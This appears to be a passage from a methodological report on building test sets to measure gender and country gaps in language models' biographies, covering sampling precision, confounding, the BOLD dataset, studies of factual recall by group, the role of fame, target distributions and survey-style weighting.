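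Measuring the gap between a country with 0.5% of the people in a test set and the rest of the world takes about 50 times as many people as an equally precise comparison of two equal groups. A list of 183 names would contain about one person from that country. WikiBio's test set would contain about 360, enough for a margin of error of 2 points. But if 16.4% of those people were women, there would be only about 60 women, and the margin of error on the gap between women and men from that country would be 5.5 points.

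An even split between men and women gives the most precise estimate only if scores vary equally within both groups. If scores vary more for women, a test set with more women than men gives a more precise estimate.

### When a gap has another cause

Men and women in a test set differ in more than gender, and these other differences can produce a score gap that looks like gender bias, a problem statisticians call confounding. Suppose a system scores 85 on athletes and 75 on everyone else, regardless of gender. If half the men in the set are athletes but only a fifth of the women are, the system scores 80 on men and 77 on women. The 3-point gap comes entirely from occupation, and a larger set drawn in the same way would measure it more precisely but not remove it.

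The example is realistic because men on Wikipedia are more often athletes, and when Yuan and colleagues tested the language model T5 on their fictional biographies, athletes were the only occupation on which it did significantly better than on the others. Their set also shows that balancing each attribute separately is not enough. They gave every occupation the same number of people, but drew the nationalities for each occupation from only five randomly chosen countries. A country drawn for athletes but not for theologians could look easier to write about because of the occupations paired with it.

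Confounding can also hide a gap. Women's biographies are more often about people born recently, so if a system writes better about recent people, this could offset worse treatment of women. Fame could raise or lower women's scores. Wagner and colleagues found that women appear in more language editions, which would help them in a test that gives the system only a name, but their shorter articles would hurt them if a system learns more from longer ones. In the pairs that Field and colleagues matched, women's articles averaged 669 words and men's 792.

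Matching can reverse a result. Field and colleagues found that, before matching, articles about Asian Americans averaged 738 words and those in the comparison group of other Americans averaged 711, so Asian Americans seemed to get more coverage. In the matched pairs, the averages were 792 words for Asian Americans and 854 for the others. Articles about African Americans and Hispanic Americans were also significantly longer before matching, but that difference disappeared in the matched pairs.

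Whether to control for occupation depends on what the tester wants to know. To test whether a system treats similar people alike, the tester should compare about equally famous women and men from the same occupations and periods. The unmatched gap between women and men is the relevant measure of the quality users get, provided that the people in the test resemble those whom users ask about. A user who gets a wrong answer about a woman is no better off if the system makes the same mistakes about obscure men.

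### BOLD, a bias test built from Wikipedia

Confounding also affects tests of how favourably a system portrays people. Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) built one of the best known, the Bias in Open-Ended Language Generation Dataset (*BOLD*), from English Wikipedia.

To make a prompt about a person, the researchers found a sentence with the person's name among its first eight words and kept the first five words plus the name, as in "Anthony Tyler Quinn is an American actor who". A language model then continued the sentence, and automatic classifiers rated the result on measures such as positive or negative sentiment. Before rating, the researchers replaced each name with "Person" so that the classifiers could not react to the name itself.

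BOLD has 23,679 prompts in five domains. Inspect Evals' *BOLD*, a version in a collection of tests hosted by the UK government, includes results for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini from July 2025. The averages in the last row are calculated from these results:

| Domain | Prompts | Share | Sentiment | Regard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profession | 10,195 | 43.1% | 0.868 | 0.841 |
| Race | 7,657 | 32.3% | 0.822 | 0.833 |
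| Gender | 3,204 | 13.5% | 0.915 | 0.895 |
| Political ideology | 1,984 | 8.4% | 0.745 | 0.540 |
| Religion | 639 | 2.7% | 0.825 | 0.808 |
| All prompts | 23,679 | 100% | 0.848 | 0.820 |
| Equal weight per domain | | | 0.835 | 0.783 |

Regard measures how positively a text portrays a group, as opposed to the text's general tone. The overall scores weight each domain's score by its number of prompts, as in the formula for *S*. Giving the domains equal weight lowers regard by almost 4 points out of 100, mainly because politics then makes up 20% of the score instead of 8.4%. The equally weighted average is not necessarily better, because the political prompts include some about fascism, and Dhamala and colleagues used regard only for gender and race because its classifier was trained on few texts about other groups.

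Other bias tests have the same problem with averages. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey of such tests, examined StereoSet, which measures whether models prefer stereotyped sentences. Race accounts for 46.3% of its items and religion for 3.8%. If a model were equally biased in every domain, removing all its racial bias would cut its average bias by almost half, while removing all its religious bias would cut it by only about 4%.

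#### How BOLD chose its people

Dhamala and colleagues used only actors for the gender prompts to keep profession from distorting the comparison. This removes the largest difference between men and women on Wikipedia, but the results are weak evidence about scientists or politicians. Some confounding may remain even among actors. The women came from Wikipedia's list of American film actresses and the men from its category of American male film actors. Editors choose whom to put on a list, while a category includes every article that carries its label, so the women may be better known on average. Long articles can also supply several prompts each, which would give famous actors more weight.

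According to the survey, 64% of the gender prompts are about men. By the variance formula, a set with this split needs only 9% more prompts than an even one to give equally precise results, so the choice of actors is a bigger concern than the balance of men and women.

For race, the numbers are a serious problem:

| Group | Prompts | Share of race prompts |
|---|---|---|
| European Americans | 4,839 | 63.2% |
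| African Americans | 1,854 | 24.2% |
| Asian Americans | 861 | 11.2% |
| Hispanic and Latino Americans | 103 | 1.3% |

The race prompts also span several professions, since they come from Wikipedia's lists of Americans by ancestry, which mix actors, musicians, entrepreneurs and others. Dhamala and colleagues found negative sentiment in 8.2% of the texts about African Americans and 7.5% of those about European Americans, counting Wikipedia's sentences together with the models' output. They treat this as evidence of bias, but a difference that small could arise because the two groups have different mixes of occupations or historical periods.

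#### Wikipedia as the baseline

BOLD's design makes it easy to compare a model's continuation with the original sentence, and to call the model biased if it is more negative than Wikipedia. But Wikipedia portrays groups differently too. These are the percentages of texts with positive regard in the gender prompts:

| Source of the text | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 37.8 | 31.1 | 6.7 |
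| CTRL, set to write like Wikipedia | 35.9 | 29.3 | 6.6 |
| GPT-2 | 21.8 | 18.6 | 3.2 |
| BERT | 23.7 | 22.2 | 1.5 |

CTRL and GPT-2 are language models from 2019. Wikipedia's text shows positive regard for men more often than for women, by 6.7 points. Measured against Wikipedia, CTRL looks nearly unbiased because it reproduces almost all of that gap. GPT-2 seems biased against men because it lowers positive regard by 16.0 points for men and 12.5 for women, yet it still writes positively about men more often. A model that treated both groups equally would seem to favour women by 6.7 points.

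The direction of the measured bias also depends on the choice of measure. Across all sources combined, negative sentiment was more common in texts about men (6.9%) than in those about women (4.7%), the opposite direction from positive regard. Dhamala and colleagues themselves warn against using Wikipedia's sentences as a fair baseline, and the survey advises against treating the prompts as neutral without further filtering.

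Some later studies still use the original Wikipedia text as a baseline. Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, trained nine small language models and compared their continuations with the original sentences. In the Wikipedia text, they found negative sentiment in 4.4% of sentences about men, 2.9% of those about women and 12.6% of those about Hispanic and Latino Americans. Most of their models produced a lower rate for Hispanic and Latino Americans, which the researchers describe as a positive, corrective trend.

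With 103 prompts, 12.6% is about 13 sentences, and the margin of error spans roughly 8% to 20%. An unusually high rate in such a small sample would probably fall in another sample of 103 Wikipedia sentences, so the models' lower rates are weak evidence that they corrected anything.

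## Whether models write worse biographies of women and of people from some countries

Models do worse on women than on men in some tests and better in others. Gaps between countries are wide for scholars but very small for national leaders. Only two of the main studies had models write whole biographies and compared the results by group, and both used models that are now old. In the other studies, researchers asked models to name people, describe them briefly or list their colleagues. These answers are easier to score than biographies, but they are only indirect evidence of how well models write them.

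### Articles written from web pages

Fan and Gardent (2022), in *Generating Full Length Wikipedia Biographies*, built a system that uses web pages to write a full article about a person. For each section, the system picks about 40 relevant sentences from search results and gives them to BART, a 2019 language model, to write the text. Fan and Gardent removed Wikipedia from the search results so that the system could not copy the article it was supposed to reproduce.

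They tested the system on a general sample of biographies and on 1,527 biographies of women in four groups. They also tested a simpler version, in which BART reads roughly the first thousand words of the search results. These are the ROUGE-L scores, which measure overlap with the Wikipedia article:

| Biographies | Simple version | Full system | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General sample | 19.0 | 21.8 | 2.8 |
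| Women (419) | 17.4 | 19.3 | 1.9 |
| Women in science (808) | 18.2 | 19.7 | 1.5 |
| Women in Asia (164) | 16.7 | 18.4 | 1.7 |
| Women in Africa (136) | 16.4 | 17.3 | 0.9 |

The full system scored 2.1 points lower on women in science than on the general sample, and 4.5 points lower on women in Africa. Fan and Gardent attribute the gaps to a lack of source material. On average, the web pages contained 39.8% of the words in the general biographies, but only 24.9% of the words in the women's biographies.

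The gains in the last column fit this explanation. Picking out relevant sentences can't help much when the search results contain few of them, and it helped least for women in Africa. The researchers checked 250 sentences from real Wikipedia articles by hand. About half of the information was missing from the web pages, and the system failed to pick out the rest. Further training on other women's biographies, which gave the system examples with little source material, raised the scores for women in Asia and Africa by only about half a point.

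The comparison is weak evidence about gender, though. The general sample includes women, so comparing against it understates the gap between women and men. If 16% of the sample were women and they scored like those in the special set, the men's average would be about 22.3, half a point above the general score. The women in the special set also came from lists of notable women, more than half were scientists, and Wikipedia's editors had rated their articles as good or better. The general sample had no such filters. The figures on web coverage may not be fully comparable either, because the pages for the general sample came from an existing dataset, while the researchers ran their own searches for the women in the special set.

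A lower ROUGE-L score doesn't mean that the system made more false statements about women. Human checkers compared 100 sections the system generated with the real Wikipedia articles and the web pages. In the generated text, 68% of the information was missing from the Wikipedia article, and the checkers could confirm only 17% of this added information from the web pages. Fan and Gardent did not split these results by group, so the study doesn't directly measure whether the system was less accurate about women.

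### Naming people from a description

Rhue, Goethals and Sundararajan (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs for Gender Disparities in Notable Persons*, reversed the task by giving models a description and asking for the name. They asked two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, who had founded a particular company, who had won the Nobel Prize in a given subject and year, and who had won the Oscar for best actor or best actress in a given year. They put each question to the models five times and counted an answer as correct if the surname matched. With the models on their least random setting, these are the shares of answers that were wrong or missing:

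| People | GPT-3.5, women | GPT-3.5, men | GPT-4, women | GPT-4, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company founders | 94.0% | 95.0% | 60.9% | 65.8% |
| Oscar winners | 37.5% | 29.2% | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| Nobel laureates | 24.1% | 35.2% | 2.0% | 4.3% |

GPT-3.5 recalled female laureates better than male ones, but actresses worse than actors. GPT-4 made so few mistakes on either list that any gap between women and men had to be small, and its difference between actresses and actors could easily be due to chance.

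Both of GPT-3.5's gaps match differences in fame. Women laureates had on average 3.6 times as many Google search results as men, while actresses had 17% fewer than actors. But Rhue and colleagues did not test whether the gaps disappear among people with similar numbers of search results. Women are only about 5% of the laureates, so a few very famous ones, such as Marie Curie, can raise their average a lot. A larger share of the women also won recently, when the news media covered the prizes more heavily online.

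In a test that leaves out refusals, as factual precision does, GPT-4 could score lower on female founders than on male founders, even though it named more of the women correctly (39.1%, against 34.2% of the men). It was more likely to invent a name when the founder was a woman and more likely to decline to answer when the founder was a man. If it invented names for 25% of the women and 15% of the men (both figures are made up), then among the questions it answered, it would be right for 39.1/(39.1 + 25), or 61%, of the women and 34.2/(34.2 + 15), or 70%, of the men.

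The invented names also followed stereotypes. Women were more than half of the founders in law and policy, but only about 20% of the names the models returned for that industry were women's. The researchers inferred founders' gender from first names, which adds some error. But for physics prizes, GPT-4's wrong answers included too many women because it kept naming Marie Curie.

### National leaders in nine languages

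Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-FAct*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write a biography of the person who led each country in 2015. They did this in nine languages, translated the results into English and scored them with an automatic version of FActScore, using English Wikipedia as the source. The table shows GPT-4's factual precision in percent:

| Language | Africa | Americas | Asia | Europe | All leaders |
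|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 62.4 | 64.1 | 62.7 | 64.0 | 63.3 |
| German | 62.2 | 64.2 | 61.6 | 62.8 | 62.7 |
| Swahili | 64.3 | 63.7 | 58.5 | 61.0 | 61.9 |
| English | 60.7 | 63.2 | 61.3 | 60.7 | 61.5 |
| French | 59.5 | 65.5 | 60.9 | 59.4 | 61.3 |
| Bengali | 57.9 | 57.4 | 58.5 | 58.9 | 58.2 |
| Arabic | 49.3 | 55.9 | 48.5 | 52.2 | 51.5 |
| Korean | 48.1 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 47.6 | 48.7 |
| Chinese | 45.3 | 50.2 | 47.9 | 51.4 | 48.7 |

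Shafayat and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is biased towards American and European leaders. The Americas come first in six of the nine languages, but the evidence for Europe is much weaker. Europe ties with Africa for last place in English and is last in French and Korean.

Most of the gaps between continents are also small enough to be chance. In English, the scores of individual leaders have a standard deviation of 8.6 points. With about 45 leaders per continent, the margin of error on the difference between two continents would be around 3.5 points, and the largest gap is 2.5. In Chinese, the gap between Europe and Africa is larger, at 6.1 points, but scores vary so much from leader to leader that the margin of error is over 9 points.

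The language of the prompt matters more. GPT-4 scored almost 15 points lower in Chinese and Korean than in Spanish. Precision doesn't measure how much a user learns. The Bengali biographies were nearly as precise as the English ones but contained far fewer correct facts, because they were shorter. Vague texts can also score well, since "attended a renowned university" counts as much as "attended MIT". This could be one reason Swahili scored slightly higher than English.

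The researchers also scored other models by language, though not by continent. GPT-3.5 scored 12% in Bengali, while GPT-4 scored 58%. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, scored 70% in English and 36% in Bengali. OpenAI's GPT-4o varied less, scoring between 51% and 65% in all nine languages.

National leaders are among the best-documented people in any country, so a small gap between them is weak evidence about gaps between, for example, novelists or members of parliament. The automatic check could also create or hide a gap if English Wikipedia covers some leaders more fully than others, although the researchers also tried Wikipedia in other languages. They did not report results by gender, and few national leaders in 2015 were women.

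### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have mostly tested what models remember about scholars. Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025), in *Remembering Unequally*, asked three models to list the co-authors of 1,596 scholars from eight world regions and ten fields. In each region and field, half of the scholars had many citations and half had few. The researchers then measured how many of each scholar's real co-authors the model had named, using the scholarly database OpenAlex:

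| Model | Highly cited scholars | Less cited scholars |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 70% | 35% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 63% | 35% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49% | 32% |

These percentages are too high because the scoring rule treats two surnames as the same if they are more than 60% similar, so "Wang" matches "Yang" and "Li" matches "Liu". This probably favours scholars with many Chinese co-authors. When Kalhor and Mashhadi required 90% similarity, DeepSeek R1's scores fell to 33% for highly cited scholars and 10% for the others. They also left out answers in which the model declined or gave a list with no support in the databases. If such answers were more common for less cited scholars, the true gap is larger.

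The regional results are harder to interpret. The models usually did better on highly cited scholars, but when the researchers used Google Scholar's shorter lists of co-authors, this advantage was weaker in sub-Saharan Africa for DeepSeek R1 and in North Africa for Mixtral. The researchers suggest that the models' training text covers less-cited scholars from these regions relatively well. But the advantage would also shrink if the models did badly on highly cited African scholars, or if these scholars had fewer citations than those elsewhere. The significance tests compare scholars within a region, so they cannot show that a model does worse on one region than on another.

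Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, tested 36 much newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave each model a person's name, job and field, and asked for about 150 words about the person. A judge model counted the person as recognised if the answer contained at least one correct, specific fact that a model could not have guessed from the question.

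On average, the models recognised computer science professors in the United States 64% of the time, compared with 33% for China and 26% for India. The comparison does not control for citations, so part of the difference could come from how much the professors had published or how often others had cited them. Li and Shi think the main cause is the amount of English text about each professor's work, such as newsletters, podcasts and tutorials.

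For gender, the results depend on the profession:

| Group | Men | Women | Men's lead in recognition (points) | Chance of a gap this large if there were no real difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science professors | 252 | 77 | 8.5 | 0.4% |
| Less-known researchers, first sample | 330 | 63 | 2.5 | 48% |
| Less-known researchers, second sample | 60 | 22 | 5.5 | 33% |
| Writers | 62 | 80 | 1.5 | 38% |
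| Comedians | 20 | 16 | 1.4 | 86% |
| Actors | 38 | 67 | 21 | under 0.1% |
| Athletes | 65 | 31 | 27 | under 0.1% |

Li and Shi attribute the large gaps for actors and athletes to their samples, in which the men were more famous than the women. They attribute the 8.5-point gap for computer science professors to bias that models learn from their training text, and say the judge may add to it. But the male professors may also be more senior or have more citations, which could contribute to the gap. The program that guessed gender from first names dropped most Chinese and Korean names, so the result applies mainly to people with Western names.

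The size of any gap also depends on the judge. In a smaller sample, replacing the original judge, a Gemini model, with GPT-5.1 lowered the recognition rate for computer science professors from 58% to 28%, though the order of the groups stayed the same.

The language of the prompt made little difference here, unlike in the test on national leaders. Translating the question into Chinese changed no group's recognition rate by more than 4 points. One reason may be that a single correct fact is enough for recognition, whereas precision depends on every claim in a biography. The models were also more than two years newer than those in the earlier test.

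Names can put people from some countries at a disadvantage too. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) compared researchers with similar numbers of citations and found that models recognised 22.6% of those with common East Asian surnames and 44.6% of those with uniquely spelled names. Databases sometimes combine the citations of researchers who share a name, so some people with common names may have been less cited than they appeared, which would exaggerate the gap. But sharing a name also makes it harder for a model to work out which facts belong to which person.

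Some studies have found little or no bias. In earlier work on co-authors, Kalhor and Mashhadi found no gender bias, although the models were more accurate for White and Asian researchers. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) reports that the papers three models recommended did not differ significantly from the real literature in their authors' gender, race or country. In *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), a study of invented author names, Chinese names made up 17.3% of the invented names and 16.2% of the names in real papers, but English and other Western names were about one and a half times as common as expected. The last two studies are weak evidence about biographies, because a model could name women at the right rate and still write inaccurate biographies of them.

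None of these studies measures the factual precision of whole biographies by gender, and the newest model with results by continent is a version of GPT-4 from late 2023. Newer models have been tested on whether they recognise a person, which requires much less than writing an accurate biography.

### Whether fame explains the gaps

Models may do worse on some groups simply because people have written less about them. There is good evidence that fame matters, including Min and colleagues' finding that precision falls for rarer people. *ADAM* (Cekinmez, Ghahroodi and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice questions about roughly 1,650 people, sampled by country population and by three levels of Wikipedia page views. Gemini Flash 2.5 scored about 15 to 20 points higher on the most viewed people than on the least viewed when it had to recall or apply facts. The gap shrank when a search step supplied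 facts about the person. The sample was well suited to comparing countries, but *ADAM* does not report results by country or gender.

With the newest models, fame may make less difference among people who are already well known. According to *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised 94.9% of the public figures in the top third by page views and 89.4% of those in the bottom third. Of the people it recognised, it gave the right gender for more than 99.9% but the right country of residence for only 87.2%.

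A model may make errors about a little-known person because it never learned the facts, or because it learned them but fails to recall them when asked. In 10 of the 13 models in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), the gap between popular and obscure facts was much larger in recall than in storage. A model that cannot recall the right answer may give a more famous one, as GPT-4 did with Marie Curie. In *Popular but Wrong* (2025), 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers were better known than the correct ones.

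To find out whether fame explains a gap between groups, a tester has to compare equally famous people. Few of the studies do this:

| Study | Comparison | Treatment of fame |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and Gardent | Women and a general sample | Measured web coverage, but did not adjust the scores |
| Rhue and colleagues | Women and men | Counted search results, but did not adjust the scores |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Continents | Chose people in the same kind of office |
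| Kalhor and Mashhadi | World regions | Separated scholars with many and few citations |
| Li and Shi | Women and men, countries, universities | Matched citations only for universities |
| Li | Types of surname | Compared researchers with similar citations |
| Cekinmez and colleagues | Levels of fame | Did not report results by group |

None of the comparisons of women and men adjusts for fame, but differences in fame could explain most of the results. Models did worse on women among actors and athletes, where the women were less famous than the men, and better on women among Nobel laureates, where the women were more famous. They showed hardly any gap among writers and comedians. If models were simply worse at recalling women, they should also have done worse on women laureates. The main exception is computer science professors, and nobody has yet tested whether that gap remains between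 equally cited men and women.

The evidence on countries is more mixed. In English, GPT-4 did about equally well on leaders from every continent, while newer models recognised American professors about twice as often as Chinese ones. Fame could explain why these results differ, since the leaders are all famous. But Li's result on surnames suggests that people from some countries can be at a disadvantage even with the same number of citations.

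#### Measuring fame

If fame is measured poorly, a gap that remains after adjusting for it may still come from fame. In Li and Shi's data, citations explained only about a fifth of the differences in how widely models recognised researchers. At the same level of citations, models recognised professors at MIT and Berkeley more often than professors at UC San Diego and UC Irvine, which suggests that citations miss much of what people write about a professor.

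Page views have the opposite strengths. They correlated with recognition at 0.83 for actors and 0.86 for athletes, but only 0.11 for computer science professors. English page views may also understate the fame of someone people mostly read about in Hindi or Arabic. A tester should therefore choose a measure that suits the profession and check whether the gap changes with a second measure.

#### How adjusting for fame can hide a disadvantage

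Even with a perfect measure of fame, adjusting for fame can hide the disadvantage that a tester wants to find. Suppose that women in some field receive half as much coverage as men with the same achievements, and that a model's score falls by 5 points each time coverage halves. The model will score 5 points lower on women than on equally accomplished men, but a tester who compares women and men with the same coverage will find no gap.

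As with controlling for occupation, the right figure depends on the question. The gap of zero means that the model does equally well on women and men when it has the same amount of text to learn from, but users experience the 5-point gap. Gender still affects the result because it affects how much people write about someone.

The choice of whom to include in a test can hide much of this disadvantage before any adjustment. For example, a test set drawn from Wikipedia at the start of 2018 would have left out the physicist Donna Strickland, who had no article then, but could have included the two men who shared the Nobel Prize with her later that year. If women with little coverage are less likely to have an article, such a test leaves out many of the women whose biographies a model would write worst.

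The cause of a gap also affects what developers can do about it. If a model has learned the facts about someone but cannot recall them, better training or prompting might help. If it never learned them, a web search can supply them if somebody has published them. For the women in Africa whom Fan and Gardent studied, better use of the search results raised the score by only 0.9 points, about a third of the gain for the general sample.

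## Choosing the demographic distribution to aim for

Before picking any people, the builder of a test set has to decide how large a share each group should have. These shares are the target distribution, and the right ones depend on what the overall score should measure:

| Target | What the overall score estimates | Share of women |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia as it is | Quality on people who already have an article | 20.4% (English, June 2026) |
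| World population | Quality on a person drawn at random | About 50% |
| Equal groups | Nothing about a real population, but comparisons between groups are the most precise | 50% |
| Real make-up of each occupation | Quality on people who do a given job | Varies by job |
| People users ask about | Quality that users get | Unknown, perhaps a third |

Wikipedia's mix of genders and nationalities suits a system that will summarise or rewrite existing articles, and a random sample of articles reproduces that mix without any labelling. It is less suitable for a tool that drafts new articles, since the share of biographies about women is higher among new articles than among existing ones.

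Dataset builders who aim to match the world population cannot simply sample real people from it, because most people have no published biography, and a model should not know much about them anyway. Rogers (2021), in *Changing the World by Changing the Data*, notes that developers want models to retain facts about presidents but not about private citizens. In practice, builders choose well-known people and use population figures only to set the gender and nationality shares. They also have to decide which period to cover. Huq and Ciampaglia cite an estimate that women are 5% to 10% of the available biographies of people born in the 17th and 18th centuries, so an equal gender split is much harder to reach for that period.

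Matching the demographics of each occupation makes the dataset resemble the workforce. If women were 20% of engineers, they would be 20% of the engineers in the dataset. But the dataset's builders would need figures for every occupation, country and period, and people with biographies are rarely typical of their profession. This target would also reproduce any past exclusion of women from an occupation.

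### The people users ask about

The gender balance of the biographies people read on Wikipedia differs from that of the biographies available. *Global gender differences in Wikipedia readership* (2020) reports that people read biographies of women nearly half as often as biographies of men, although there were about eight times as many biographies of men. Women would then be the subjects of almost a third of the biographies people read but only a ninth of those available. The eight-to-one ratio is too high for English Wikipedia, where it was about 4.5 to one in December 2019. Even at 4.5 to one, the average woman's biography would be read about twice as often as the average man's.

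Users also ask about many people and things that Wikipedia doesn't cover. *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) collected 7,917 names of people, places, products and other things from real conversations with chatbots. About 52% had no Wikipedia page, and models made more false statements about these. People were one of the largest categories and one of the hardest, with GPT-4o's factual precision at 88% on people compared with 92% overall. A test drawn from Wikipedia therefore probably overstates how well a model answers users' questions.

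This collection is also selective. It includes only English messages and excludes names with several meanings or no usable web pages, which probably removed many people with common names or little coverage. Gender and nationality were not reported, so a dataset builder cannot take target shares from it.

The target distribution also depends on which users the builder has in mind. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, reports that programming made up a larger share of men's conversations than of women's in Brazil, by roughly 3 to 11 percentage points. In Nigeria, women asked about health more often than men did, by 2 to 11 points. The study did not count questions about people, but those probably vary too. If users seldom ask about African novelists because they have read little about them, a target based on users' questions will give those novelists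 little weight.

### Where the targets conflict

Weighting every country equally gives Andorra, with about 80,000 people, as much weight as India, with more than 1.4 billion. In a dataset of 1,000 biographies covering 195 countries, each country would have about five. Weighting by population would instead give India about 175 biographies and Andorra almost certainly none.

Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, propose a way to measure how well opinion surveys match the world's population. They count every person equally, which they call a defensible default but not the only defensible choice. As a compromise for planning a sample, they also offer the option of giving each group a share proportional to the square root of its population share. India would then have about 130 times as many people in the test as Andorra, instead of about 17,500 times.

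The choice of target changes scores more readily than rankings. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) rescored 15 models on MMLU, an exam for language models, under three targets fixed in advance. One gave every subject equal weight, one weighted subjects by their number of questions, and one doubled the weight of 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The scores changed but the ranking did not. The best model led the runner-up by 9.8 to 10.7 points under all three targets, so a change at the top was unlikely. Fixing the targets in advance is still good practice, because it stops testers from picking the one that gives their preferred system the best result.

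### Whether to alter the distribution at all

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argues that web text is already a selection, however much of it there is. The argument was originally about training data, but it is also a reply to researchers who object to adjusting a dataset's mix at all. Some people have no internet access, and those who do contribute unequally. In a 2016 survey, 67% of Reddit's US users were men, and other surveys found that only 8.8% to 15% of Wikipedia's editors were women or girls. Developers then filter what they collect. For one large dataset, they discarded every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them sexual, and so probably lost pages written by and for LGBTQ people. Bender and colleagues want developers to decide deliberately what to include and to document it.

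Goldberg (2021), in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, agrees with much of this but defends models that reflect language as people use it. Goldberg argues that a model that has never seen a slur cannot recognise abuse, and that a scholar studying a society through its texts needs a model that keeps the prejudices in them. Goldberg adds that people disagree about how the world should be, so a corrected dataset reflects the politics of whoever corrected it. Models of actual language use and models trained on corrected data may both be valid, depending on the purpose. One reader replied that this argument leaves open whether web text represents real language use at all.

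Rogers reviews both sides and accepts part of Goldberg's case, that researchers who study a phenomenon should not alter a representative sample of it. But most developers want a system that performs a task, and a representative sample can be poorly suited to that. Everyday questions are mostly about the time and the weather, so a representative sample of them would be of little use for a question-answering system. Rogers also argues that using whatever data is easiest to get is itself a choice about what to include.

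A harder objection is that no list of groups is right everywhere. Skin tone, for example, stands for race in the United States but for ethnicity, caste and class in India. Rogers, who gives this example, accepts the objection and asks dataset builders to state which groups they chose so that others can judge whether the choice suits them.

Yuan and colleagues hold that researchers should be able to test on both the real-world demographic distribution and a more even one. They admit that adjusting one group's share tends to change others unintentionally.

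Using both distributions is best for test sets, and it is easier than with training data, because a developer must choose one mix to train a model, while a tester can calculate several averages from the same scores. Goldberg's argument is a good reason to publish a score that matches Wikipedia's mix if the system will work on Wikipedia, but a weak reason to publish only that score, because Wikipedia does not faithfully represent notable people in general.

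### Weighting and collecting more people

A tester whose set has the wrong mix can count some people more than others:

weight = target share ÷ sample share

*Post-Stratification Challenges* (Junker, 2012) gives the example of a survey that only 20 students answered. Two of them, or 10%, were men studying liberal arts, who made up 19% of the university, so each of the two gets a weight of 1.90. To get the weighted score, the tester multiplies each person's score by their weight, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the weights.

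Weighting makes the average less precise, because it then depends heavily on a few people. If scores vary equally within each group, the effective sample size measures the loss:

effective sample size = (Σ*w*)² ÷ Σ*w*²

Here *w* is each person's weight and Σ means the sum over everyone. The result is the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision. Suppose a set has 1,000 biographies, 20% of them about women, and the target is 50%:

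- Each woman's weight is 0.50 ÷ 0.20 = 2.5, and each man's is 0.50 ÷ 0.80 = 0.625.
- The weights add up to 200 × 2.5 + 800 × 0.625 = 1,000.
- Their squares add up to 200 × 6.25 + 800 × 0.390625 = 1,562.5.
- The effective sample size is 1,000² ÷ 1,562.5 = 640.

The tester has checked 1,000 biographies, but the result is only as precise as one from 640. If women were 5% of the set, it would be as precise as one from 190.

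Collecting more biographies of women recovers this precision efficiently. Adding 100 women to the original set raises the effective size from 640 to 873, whereas adding 100 men raises it only to 655.

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), a study of how to compare language models fairly, treats a low ratio of effective to actual sample size as a warning sign. The ratio was at least 0.5 in 115 of its 120 comparisons, but the lowest was 0.144. The set of 1,000 biographies has a ratio of 0.64, which passes this check.

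A dataset can have the right totals and still lose a lot of precision when it is weighted. Hadfield and Konya examined seven rounds of a global survey that averaged 1,075 people each. Women and men were almost perfectly balanced, but weighting people by country, gender and age together reduced the average effective sample size to 189.

Sometimes a dataset builder knows the target share of women and of each region, but not of combinations such as African women. Raking adjusts the sample's weights to match one set of totals, then the next, and repeats until all of them fit. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) applied it to a large collection of invented people, using the totals for three attributes. Afterwards, only 0.5% to 0.7% of the total weight was in the wrong combination of attributes. Raking may work less well on biographies, because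 it preserves the associations between attributes in the original sample. If African women are scarcer in that sample than you would expect from the separate totals for Africans and women, they will usually still be too scarce after raking.

### What weighting cannot repair

Weighting cannot correct for an empty cell, because the formula would divide by zero and there is no score to multiply. If a program skips the cell and rescales the other weights to add up to 100%, the resulting average excludes the missing group.

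Weighting is also unreliable when a group has very few names on the list. African women are about 9.5% of the world's population, so if a list of 183 names included only one, she would need a weight of about 17, where the average weight is 1, to match that share. If the system's score on her biography fell from 80 to 20, its overall score would drop by 5.7 points.

Junker suggests using fewer attributes when cells are empty, for example by weighting on region alone. This assumes the system would do as well on the missing women as on the men from their region, which is often what the tester wants to find out. It is better to find real people for the cell or, if that is impossible, to narrow the claim. *Construction and use of sample weights* (Yansaneh, 2003), a draft chapter for a United Nations handbook on household surveys, requires reports to state which areas a survey left out, even when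 war made them unreachable.

Weighting also assumes that the people in each cell are typical of their group. Wagner and colleagues found that women on Wikipedia are better known on average than men, so giving them more weight increases the share of well-known women rather than of women in general. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018) shows how serious this problem can be in opt-in surveys. Across 24 questions with known answers, the average error was 8.4 percentage points before weighting and still at least 6 after the best adjustment.

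### Including non-binary people

Non-binary people are a small share of the population, so a test set that matches population proportions can measure almost nothing about them. If they were 1% of the target distribution, a set of 1,000 people would include ten. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on the average score for those ten would be about 12 points. At 0.09%, the share Wikidata records for all genders other than man and woman, the set would include about one person.

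Yuan and colleagues generated equal shares of men, women and non-binary people for SynthBio. In the final set, 23% of the texts use mostly "they". Equal shares are good for comparing the three groups, but weighting 1,000 people so that non-binary people count for 1% would leave an effective sample size of 680.

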